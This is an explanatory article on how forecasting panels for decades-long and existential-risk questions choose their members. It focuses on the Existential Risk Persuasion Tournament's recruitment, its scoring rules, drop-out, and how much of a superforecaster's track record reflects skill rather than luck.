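# Choosing forecasters for long-horizon and existential-risk panels

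## Why is it hard to choose forecasters for questions that resolve in decades or never?

A forecasting panel is a group of people who estimate the probabilities of future events for an organiser. Each member gives a number, such as a 70% chance that a government will fall within the year, and the organiser usually takes the median or average. For example, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an economic panel, has collected expectations about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

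In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panels to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pathogens or other causes would wipe out humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, said the motive was that policy debates about these risks already rest on probabilities, mostly unstated ones (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Many people who wanted a figure cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had published a table of his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020).

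A panel replaces one person's judgement with that of many, but someone still has to choose its members. Any rule that admits some candidates and rejects others is a screen. For a panel on next year's elections, the organiser can test a screen by waiting for the results and checking whether it picked good forecasters. That test doesn't work for a panel on extinction by 2100, because the results come too late to help or never come.

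### How forecasts get their scores

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known, and from then on anyone can score the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will hold until December. If it holds, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it breaks, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Some authors double the formula, so that scores run from 0 to 2 and a 50% answer earns 0.5. Halving their figures gives the version here.)

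The Brier score squares the distance between forecast and outcome so that forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, stating *p* while believing *q* adds exactly (*p* − *q*)² to the expected score. A rule that rewards honesty in this way is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared distance is not one, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from answering 70% and 0.30 from answering 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

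One score is very weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who correctly gives an event an 80% chance still gets a Brier score of 0.64 one time in five, when the event doesn't happen. Organisers therefore average scores over many questions. Some questions are easier than others, so they compare each forecaster with people who answered the same ones. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that produced the first "superforecasters", posed more than 100 questions in a season of about nine months.

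### Record, test or subject knowledge

An organiser can choose forecasters by record, inviting people who scored well on earlier questions. The best-known examples are superforecasters, who earned the title by finishing near the top of a large tournament. Choosing by test is quicker. Candidates take short exercises in numeracy, reasoning or knowledge, and the organiser admits those who do well. An organiser can also choose by subject knowledge, looking for domain experts with publications, degrees or jobs in the field.

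*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to find skilled forecasters, distinguishes them from experts. A résumé is enough to identify an expert, but identifying a skilled forecaster requires a set of tracked and scored forecasts. How much the two groups overlap has to be measured rather than assumed.

There is a decent case for using either experts or superforecasters to forecast long-run risks. FRI, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, described them as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Karger argued roughly that superforecasters have shown they are accurate in ordinary times, but if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, that record may count for less than an expert's knowledge. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments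 of Existential Risk*, said nobody knew who would do best. Their educated guesses were that generalists would out-predict specialists and that specialists would be better at devising early-warning questions, and they gave even odds that mixed teams would beat both.

To know whether a screen works, we need its predictive validity, the degree to which scores on it predict later accuracy on the questions the panel is for. Measuring this means scoring a wide range of candidates on the screen, having all of them forecast (including those the screen would have rejected), waiting for the questions to resolve, and correlating their screen scores with their accuracy. A correlation near zero means that a lottery would have picked the panel just as well. Atanasov and Himmelstein gather correlations of this kind for measures from more than 20 manuscripts, and they can compute new ones from Good Judgment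 Project data because those questions resolved within months.

### Three gaps between the screen and the target

Even a strong correlation on tournament questions leaves a lot of ground to cover before it bears on extinction by 2100.

The most obvious problem is that these questions look much further ahead than those in past forecasting tournaments. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that most Good Judgment Project forecasts looked one to six months ahead, and he counts a forecast as long-range only if it looks at least ten years ahead. A question asked in 2022 about 2100 looks 78 years ahead, 156 times as far as a six-month question. A longer horizon may also change which abilities matter. Karger and colleagues interpret the earlier tournaments as favouring people who revise their beliefs well over short periods. Someone who is good at revising forecasts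 as news arrives has little chance to use that skill when giving a single forecast for the end of the century.

Superforecasters also proved themselves on different subjects, such as foreign elections, gold prices and protests, while the target questions concern machine learning, pathogens and nuclear arsenals. It is unclear how wide this gap is. Whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on how states fight, regulate and respond to warnings, which a geopolitical forecaster may understand better than an AI researcher. It also depends on how the technology develops, which the researcher probably understands better.

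The gap in probability range gets less attention, and it may be the worst of the three. According to Karger, most of the evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions with true answers between 20% and 80%, but extinction forecasts are often below 1%. Psychologists have known since the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise. Someone who can tell 60% from 70% may be unable to tell 1% from 0.01%.

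The Brier score is poorly suited to comparing forecasts of very unlikely events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero, a difference that the noise from any ordinary question would swamp. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty under this score, whereas the maximum Brier penalty is finite and the forecaster can still recover from it. This gives forecasters a good reason to avoid careless zeros, but their logarithmic scores will still barely differ unless a rare event happens.

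The gaps can occur one at a time. A ten-year forecast of a country's defence spending has mainly a horizon gap, a question about an AI benchmark next spring has mainly a subject gap, and a question about a nuclear detonation within twelve months has mainly a range gap. Researchers can use such questions to study each gap separately. A question about extinction by 2100 has all the gaps at once, and forecasters who do well across one gap may not do well across the others.

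### A worked example: 0.38% against 3%

Take two forecasters. One gives a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the other gives 3%. (The figures are those of the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts.) Suppose that 2100 arrives and humanity is still here. The low forecaster had given this outcome a probability of 99.62%, the high forecaster 97%. The likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the outcome was on one forecast than on the other, is

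0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03.

After a 78-year wait, a judge who started at even odds on which of the two figures was right would now put only 50.7% on the lower one.

More questions would help if they existed. For independent questions the ratios multiply, so after *n* questions with the same two forecasts, all resolving "no", the combined ratio is (0.9962/0.97)ⁿ to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 requires *n* to be at least ln 20 / ln(0.9962/0.97) ≈ 112.4, so 113 questions would all have to resolve "no". With forecasts of 30% and 60%, six "no" resolutions would be enough, because each multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

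A single "yes" would carry far more information than a "no". It would shift the odds by 0.03/0.0038, or about 7.9 to 1, towards the high forecaster, and it would take 78 further "no" answers to cancel that. So a large enough collection of rare events that people survive could, in principle, sort good forecasters from bad ones in this range. But extinction can happen only once, and extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 are overlapping versions of the same event, not independent trials. If it did happen, nobody would be left to score the two forecasters, so the target question can never validate the screen.

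Karger made the same point. If people forecast a batch of one-in-a-billion events, almost certainly none will happen, whether a given forecaster said 1% or one in a million, so "you'll never really know who was right." He also warned that the truth may lie well below 0.38% or well above 3%, which the likelihood ratio above can't show because it only compares the two forecasts with each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, also acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

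The disagreement still matters, because an analyst who multiplies the probability of extinction by the harm it would cause gets an expected loss about eight times as large from the 3% figure as from the 0.38% one. That difference could reverse a policy decision, but it barely affects forecasters' scores.

Some long-horizon questions can eventually be scored. Survivors could score a question about catastrophe, which the XPT defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. A forecast of when AI will reach a defined level can be scored if AI reaches it. But testing whether a screen picks good forecasters takes as long as the questions take to resolve. An organiser who adopts a screen for ten-year questions in 2026 will get the first proper result in 2036. Muehlhauser describes the ideal study as a series of experiments set up in advance, with many forecasts and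 several methods, and notes that each experiment would take ten years or more to report.

### Indirect evidence

An organiser who needs a panel now can't wait to see who is right about the long-run questions, so they have to choose forecasters on other evidence. The most common substitute is short-run accuracy. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 XPT questions that had already resolved and compares short-term skill with views about long-term risk. The same people answered both sorts of question, and some of the short-run ones concern AI, so the two sets are closer in subject, but they still differ in horizon. Two people who disagree wildly about 2100 may also agree about the next two years, since a flat line and an exponential curve look much alike near the start. Their short-run scores would then not help the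 organiser decide which of them to believe.

Long-range accuracy can be tested directly with old forecasts whose dates have passed, such as predictions made in 1970 about 2000. Muehlhauser looked for collections of such forecasts and found them very hard to use. One forecast from 1964 had "reliable weather forecasts" coming into use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Another, from 1980, expected 400 cities to pass a million inhabitants by 2000, which is precise enough, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year. Hardly any of the old forecasters stated a probability, so readers can't tell a modest guess from a confident claim. There is also usually no naive forecast from the same date for comparison, so a run of correct predictions may only mean that the questions were easy. The best candidate he found was a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who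 asked experts for political and economic forecasts 1 to 25 years ahead.

Forecasters' agreement with one another can be measured immediately, at any horizon. In a 2022 report, Karger and colleagues propose putting accurate forecasters into separate teams and having each team predict the other's median forecast, so that feedback on a 25-year question arrives within days. This tests intersubjective accuracy, which is how closely a person predicts what a chosen group of other people will forecast. The method avoids all three gaps because it never uses the outcome, but that is also its weakness. Karger and colleagues call it a silver standard and concede that two teams may converge on a shared misconception.

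Seed questions suit panels of domain experts. The organiser asks each expert questions from their field whose answers the organiser already has or soon will have, then checks the expert's stated confidence against those answers. If an expert is 90% confident in each of twenty statements, about eighteen should turn out to be true. The best-known version is the classical method, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Seed questions are closer to the panel's subject than election forecasts are, but because they need answers now or soon, they can't show whether a toxicologist who is well calibrated on last year's data is also well calibrated about 2100.

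## How did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament choose its participants?

The XPT began with a grant application that Karger and Philip Tetlock wrote in the summer of 2021. They wanted several hundred people to answer the same questions, because the existing estimates were scattered and hard to compare. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had found a survey that people filled in quickly at a conference and a few reports that each gave one person's estimate.

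The tournament's organisers could easily find people with a forecasting record because Tetlock's earlier work had already identified the superforecasters. They had no equivalent list of experts on existential risk, so they had to advertise for experts and then decide which applicants qualified.

### Recruiting the experts

Recruitment started with a short online form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, named after the project's working title. It asked for an email address, and Tetlock's team promised a longer survey within a couple of weeks. The team then posted a public call on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a deadline of 13 May 2022. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members treat existential risk as a priority.)

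The requirements for applying were modest. The team wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and it encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they qualified. Applicants needed at least three free hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The call for applicants included an endorsement from the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of EA, who described taking part as very high-impact. His endorsement would appeal most to readers who already thought existential risk was important.

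*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the full report on the tournament, describes how the organisers also recruited outside the forum. They contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and research laboratories at universities and companies. They advertised on blogs and Twitter and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied.

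Two analysts then independently categorised each applicant by publications and work history. When they disagreed, they held a group discussion and a third rater decided. The organisers offered places to the applicants they judged to have the most expertise.

Karger also wanted the number of experts on each topic to be roughly in proportion to the number of questions about it, so AI specialists got more places than climate specialists. This is a sensible way to staff a tournament, but it makes the mix of experts depend on the organisers' list of questions, so a median taken across all the experts will lean towards the AI specialists.

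The published account of the selection mentions only applicants' backgrounds, not their forecasting ability. The application survey included some forecasting questions, and accurate answers improved an applicant's chance of winning one of ten $2,000 prizes. The organisers could also have used these answers to screen applicants, but the report doesn't mention their doing so.

"Most expertise" is also hard to define. A machine learning professor who has never thought about catastrophe has a claim to be an expert on AI risk, and so does a think-tank researcher who has thought about little else but has never trained a model. Analysts can rank professors against professors and researchers against researchers, but ranking a professor against a researcher requires deciding which kind of knowledge matters more. Karger concedes that the team had no good definition of an expert.

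### Recruiting the superforecasters

Karger's team approached many superforecasters personally and also posted on the forum where they coordinate their projects. Here the title itself was the screen. Candidates still had to want to do it, and three told Karger they would rather not, because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks. (Refusals like these are one way in which self-selection may have shifted the medians.)

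The superforecaster group may have included someone who was not a superforecaster. One participant wrote afterwards that they had apparently been misclassified in this way, though this is a single unconfirmed account.

### Who was on the panel

The tournament had 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The analysts classed 32 of the experts as AI specialists, 15 as generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 as specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Some of FRI's web pages reverse the two totals. For example, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the introduction to a series of forum posts, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The five expert categories add up to 80, which supports the totals in the tournament report.

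The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Karger said they may have been younger on average than the people one usually thinks of as experts.

In a survey, 44% of the experts reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Two hundred hours is about four hours a week, so most of the experts were far from working on existential risk full time. They may still have relevant knowledge. A virologist who never works on extinction, for example, may know far more than most people about what a pathogen can do.

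The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an EA meetup (about 42% against 9%), according to a passage of the report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. Attendance is a weak sign of commitment, since the figures include people who went once out of curiosity as well as people who work for EA organisations. Still, it is hard to believe that close to two in five of the world's AI, nuclear, biological and climate specialists have been to one. The organisers had recruited through a network in which concern about existential risk was already common.

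For each question, the report separates domain experts from the other experts. A climate scientist counts as a domain expert on a climate question but not on an AI question. This keeps the biologists' forecasts about AI out of the AI experts' median, but it also makes the samples small. Any figure from AI experts is based on at most 32 people, and Karger put the number of nuclear experts at "10ish".

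### Four stages of forecasting

Before the tournament, the organisers spent about six months writing definitions. Earlier discussions of "AI risk" had covered anything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction, and the team wanted everyone to be forecasting the same event. Participants then worked through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts privately, before seeing anyone else's.
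2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the subjects, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams into mixed ones, and members revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made any final changes.

All participants had to answer the questions about existential risk. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI spending, and could answer more. Some answered all of them. The organisers asked for written reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and Karger estimated that this produced more than five million words.

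The first stage is useful for judging the choice of participants because it recorded what each group believed before discussion. By the last stage, superforecasters and experts could have changed their forecasts in response to each other's arguments.

### Pay and bonuses

The public call offered participants $2,000 to $10,000 each, depending on engagement and accuracy. At the minimum commitment of three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, the lowest payment works out to $42 to $56 an hour. That is decent pay for a graduate student but probably not enough on its own to attract a senior researcher at an AI company.

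The organisers set aside grant money to pay accuracy bonuses for short-run questions in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. To reward persuasion, they also gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. FRI later scored 38 near-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

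Few people will work harder now for a small accuracy bonus paid in 2100, so the organisers asked for two kinds of answer on the long-run questions. Participants first stated their own beliefs, with no payment for accuracy. They then predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and earned a reward for coming close.

The report's headline medians come mainly from the first kind of answer, so the XPT's payments for accuracy mostly didn't apply to its best-known numbers. Participants still had to defend those answers to teammates, which gave them some reason to think carefully, but that isn't the same as being scored. Karger defended the choice by saying that earlier studies had also simply asked experts what they thought, which makes the answers comparable.

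### Drop-out

According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Applied to the starting numbers, those rates leave about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. The panel therefore began with roughly equal groups and finished with nearly two superforecasters for every expert. If AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, only about 16 of them remained at the last stage.

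Taking part was a lot of work. One participant, commenting on the announcement, reported spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. This person recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded, and feeling little connection with a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter argued that joining was a stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who had probably already made time for forecasting tournaments. That could plausibly explain some of the difference in drop-out between the two groups, though nobody has tested this.

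Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that drop-out was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but that he worried less about its effect on the medians. Those who stayed barely changed their forecasts, and he thought that most of those who left wouldn't have changed theirs much either. His view of the leavers is a guess, but the organisers can partly check the effect on the medians because they have the initial forecasts of anyone who left after the first stage. If those forecasts resembled the initial forecasts of the people who stayed, losing the leavers had little effect on the medians.

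None of this accounts for people who never joined, such as an expert who read the call and decided that four months was too long, because they left no forecasts to compare.

### The headline medians

The medians below, which Karger gave to Rodriguez and Harris, are for events by 2100. Catastrophe again means at least 10% of humanity dying within a five-year period.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
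|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Human extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | almost identical | about 1 |

The first and third rows are easy to mix up. At one point in the interview, Karger himself recalled the AI figures as 6% and 1%, which are the medians for extinction from any cause.

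How large the disagreement looks depends on the measure. FRI stressed that the groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. On extinction from nuclear war, the gap was less than half a percentage point, but the experts' figure was still about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI. The ratio is what matters for an expected loss, but someone who wants to know whether a risk is above a fixed threshold, such as 5%, needs the absolute figures.

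The bottom row covers events such as asteroid impacts, for which scientists can estimate a base rate from the geological record. Karger had wondered whether experts would be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. Experts and superforecasters agreed on non-human causes, which counts against that idea. But this is only one question, and both groups could have found the same published estimates. The two groups can settle on the same tiny number when they have data to start from, but that is little evidence of which group forecasts better without it.

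The two groups were closer on the development of AI than on its dangers. The experts' median date for an AI system meeting a long list of capabilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060, so the superforecasters did not simply expect AI to stall. The groups differed much more over the consequences. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual growth in world output would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

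FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. This unscreened group's medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, who had been carefully recruited. Karger at first wondered whether the team had learned anything by asking those two groups.

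The team then asked the same people again, but first showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities. The median estimate fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause. Changing how the question was asked changed the AI estimate 600,000-fold, whereas asking AI experts instead of superforecasters made an eightfold difference.

The new figures aren't necessarily better. When FRI removed the lowest examples from the list in a follow-up, several people chose whatever was now the lowest number, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific value. At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the exercise with the XPT's own participants. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That's reasonable,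 but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public could be far too large to ignore.

### Four months of debate

The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

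Most of that narrowing came from the experts, and it isn't clear that argument caused it. The change is statistically significant by the usual test if each forecast is independent, but teammates who have debated for weeks don't make independent forecasts. Karger also suggested that news during the tournament may have made the experts less worried. Half of the experts had also left by then. The organisers had too few early forecasts on the 45 shorter-run questions to measure movement.

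The quality of the debate varied a lot. Karger, who followed it as it happened, called some exchanges excellent and compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." In some, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and neither would get any further. In others, someone pointed out a fact a teammate had missed, and the teammate revised the forecast.

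In their journal article, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal Bayesian reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when any embarrassing feedback is far in the future.

Another, more mundane explanation is the tournament's format and participants' fatigue. Participants typed comments on a website, with no required calls and nobody to help them find the source of a disagreement. Some commenters on FRI's announcement said that by the time the superforecasters and experts met and could try to persuade each other, motivation had faded and forum activity was no longer compulsory.

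However, the tournament's format can't fully explain why participants converged so little. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and had them spend perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger judged that they came to understand one another's arguments well, but their views still converged very little.

### What the sample represents

The XPT had no sampling frame for its experts, meaning a list of people from which to draw invitations. Nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements or received a forwarded email, so it is impossible to calculate a response rate. If a pollster invited 2,000 AI researchers from a list and 300 replied, readers would know that 15% responded and could compare those who replied with those who didn't.

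Karger calls the participants a convenience sample, meaning people who were reachable and willing, with no known relation to a wider population. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers weren't claiming to have a random set of experts from the United States or the world. An appendix to the report includes a similar warning that the experts who signed up can't be taken as representative of their fields. People who quote the results tend to leave this caveat out. The statement "AI experts put the risk at 3%" describes the AI specialists who heard about this tournament, passed the screen and agreed to take part, not the whole profession.

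The report gives confidence intervals for its medians, and one reader pointed out that those for extinction from any cause look narrow, with the superforecasters' upper bound only about twice their lower bound. These intervals estimate how much the median would vary if chance had picked different people from the same pool, but not how far it would move if the organisers had recruited from a different pool, such as researchers who publish at a large machine-learning conference.

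The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 1 August. In a later comment under FRI's announcement, The Unjournal said the evaluators had wanted more statistical inference. It had used a language model to compare the report with the journal article, and according to the model's output, the article hadn't added this. The Unjournal acknowledged that the model or the evaluators might be wrong. More inference would show how firmly the data support a difference between these two groups, but it wouldn't make the experts more representative.

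Karger accepts the criticism of the expert sample and described the recruitment as somewhat ad hoc. Given another chance, he would like to start with perhaps 2,000 people selected by a stated rule, draw a sample from them, and explain how the participants relate to the larger group. He gave the example of AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, which surveys computer-science authors. Many of those authors don't reply either, but readers at least know whom the organisers invited.

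## What does a track record certify?

Like the XPT, FRI's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes superforecasters. They earned that title in one kind of contest, and the title's value to an organiser depends on what the contest rewarded and how much of their success was luck.

### The tournament behind the title

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four yearly forecasting tournaments. Five university teams competed to find the best ways to collect and combine probabilities from a crowd (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. An early question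 was who would become president of Russia in 2012. Others concerned the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Zimbabwe (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

At the end of each season the project took its top 2% of forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. In the second year it had five of these teams, with 12 members each.

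AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most of the events forecast in the project were months to a year away. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. Skill also looked fairly general. People who did well on one region tended to do well on others, and those who did well on shorter questions tended to do well on longer ones. But Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In his earlier study of experts, accuracy had declined toward chance by five years out.

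The tournament also rewarded speed, because IARPA averaged scores over every day that a question was open. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% on an event that happens after 100 days, and one moves to 95% on day 20 and the other on day 60. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 a day and a forecast of 95% scores 0.0025, where lower is better. The early mover therefore averages 0.052 and the late mover 0.151, almost three times as much, even though they end with the same forecast. This is consistent with Mellers and colleagues' finding that frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy.

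Reading a question's small print also helps forecasters score well. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of FRI's work on LEAP, explains how he forecast whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2% for 2027 and 80% for 2040. That was sensible and should help his score, but reading the small print is little help in judging whether AI will cause human extinction.

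To forecast the growth of self-driving taxis, one forecaster started from their 0.27% share of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 and assumed that it would roughly double each year. His medians were therefore 2.2% for 2027, after three doublings, and 17.3% for 2030, after six. He then considered how he might be wrong. Forecasters can use this method wherever there is a trend to extend, but there is no such trend for extinction, so they have to rely on argument instead.

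### How much of winning is luck?

Any contest with thousands of entrants will have some lucky winners. To see how many, treat each person's score for a season as skill plus luck, with the two independent and normally distributed, and count higher scores as better. Everyone in the top 2% then scored at least 2.05 standard deviations above the mean. Their average is the height of the normal curve at that cut-off divided by the share of people beyond it:

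0.0484 / 0.02 = 2.42 standard deviations.

Now let *r* be the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable skill. The best estimate of a person's skill is *r* times their score. If *r* is one half, the winners' expected true advantage is 0.5 × 2.42 = 1.21, and the remaining 1.21 was luck. In a second season of the same length they would average 1.21, though none of them had become any worse at forecasting. This is regression toward the mean. (The winners would still be very good. Skill varies less than scores do, so an advantage of 1.21 puts their average skill about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean when the unit is the spread of skill itself.)

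More questions raise *r*, because luck averages out and skill doesn't. If luck is independent across questions, and skill and luck matter equally over a season of 100 questions, then *r* = *n* / (*n* + 100) for *n* questions.

| Scored questions | Share of variance due to skill | Top 2%'s expected score in a second season of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 50% | 1.21 |
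| 200 | 67% | 1.61 |
| 500 | 83% | 2.02 |
| 900 | 90% | 2.18 |

The break-even point of 100 questions is an assumption chosen to make the sums easy. Real questions also overlap. Twenty questions about one war may all depend on the same offensive, in which case an organiser learns little more from them than from two or three independent questions.

AI Impacts, citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between Good Judgment Project forecasters' performance in one year and the next. In the model above that correlation is *r*, so the top 2% should have fallen from 2.42 to about 1.57. Forecasting skill is clearly real and fairly stable. The volunteers' effort must also have varied from year to year, which would have lowered the correlation.

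The book also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. This is surprisingly high, because with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. Keeping 70% there would take a correlation of roughly 0.95.

The accounts also differ on whether the superforecasters regressed. Tetlock and colleagues reported that they did not regress toward the mean and that they improved on the standard measures of accuracy. A blog post accompanying the AI Impacts page mentions "some regression to the mean". Both can be true, since a group can keep its average while some members drop out of the top 2%. But with a correlation of 0.65, the group's average should have fallen too, unless something else raised it.

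The most likely explanation is that the project gave the winners a flattering title and a dozen excellent teammates after it chose them. Teamwork alone improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy by roughly 10%, and working with other superforecasters may have helped more. The normal curve could also fit badly at the extremes, and the figures may leave out people who quit between seasons. The project's 2015 article, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, concluded that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created.

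The size of each part is unknown. Before the experiment, some experts the project consulted expected the label to make the winners overconfident, while others expected it to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tetlock and colleagues wanted later tournaments to test how superforecasters would perform without the label and how ordinary forecasters would perform with a flattering one. This matters to an organiser because a superforecaster who submits one private estimate brings whatever skill the tournament discovered, but not the teammates and constant feedback that helped create the record.

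### Becoming a superforecaster after 2015

New superforecasters have continued to emerge since the IARPA tournament ended in 2015. Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the project, recruits from Good Judgment Open, a public site it runs. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that the site is for anyone who wants to improve and is not a scientific research project.

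In the prediction-market question *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, a user quotes the company's rules. Candidates must have forecast on at least 100 questions, over any number of years. Each autumn the company looks for people who consistently beat the crowd, paying most attention to their average accuracy per closed question. It also considers the quality of their comments and whether they would make good teammates. Those it picks may then serve a three-month probation.

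This process is stricter than the original in some ways. A candidate needs more than a good score, and probation gives the company a second look, which should catch some of those who were just lucky. But candidates choose their own questions, so someone can build up a good average on subjects where the crowd makes little effort, and people who answered different questions are hard to compare. The company also sells forecasts, so it has reasons other than accuracy to prefer clear writers and pleasant colleagues.

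Some of LEAP's 60 superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA tournament and others through Good Judgment Inc, but FRI's account doesn't say how many came from each. A LEAP median for "superforecasters" therefore combines forecasts from people whose qualifying scores are more than a decade old with forecasts from people who qualified later under a different procedure.

### Leaderboards and what moves people up them

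An organiser who wants forecasters with more recent track records can look at public platforms. The best known is Metaculus, which has more than 11,000 resolved questions. It uses its leaderboards to select paid "Pro Forecasters" to work on projects for clients such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The published criteria for Metaculus Pros have been fairly loose. The Federation of American Scientists interview *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger* lists three: a score in the top 2% of users, at least a year of forecasting, and a history of explaining one's reasoning in comments. Metaculus later gave much more demanding figures in reply to a critic who had suggested its Pros were whoever had done best last quarter. According to Metaculus, every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions and the median Pro has over 900.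 It estimates that each has ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform's forecasters at some point.

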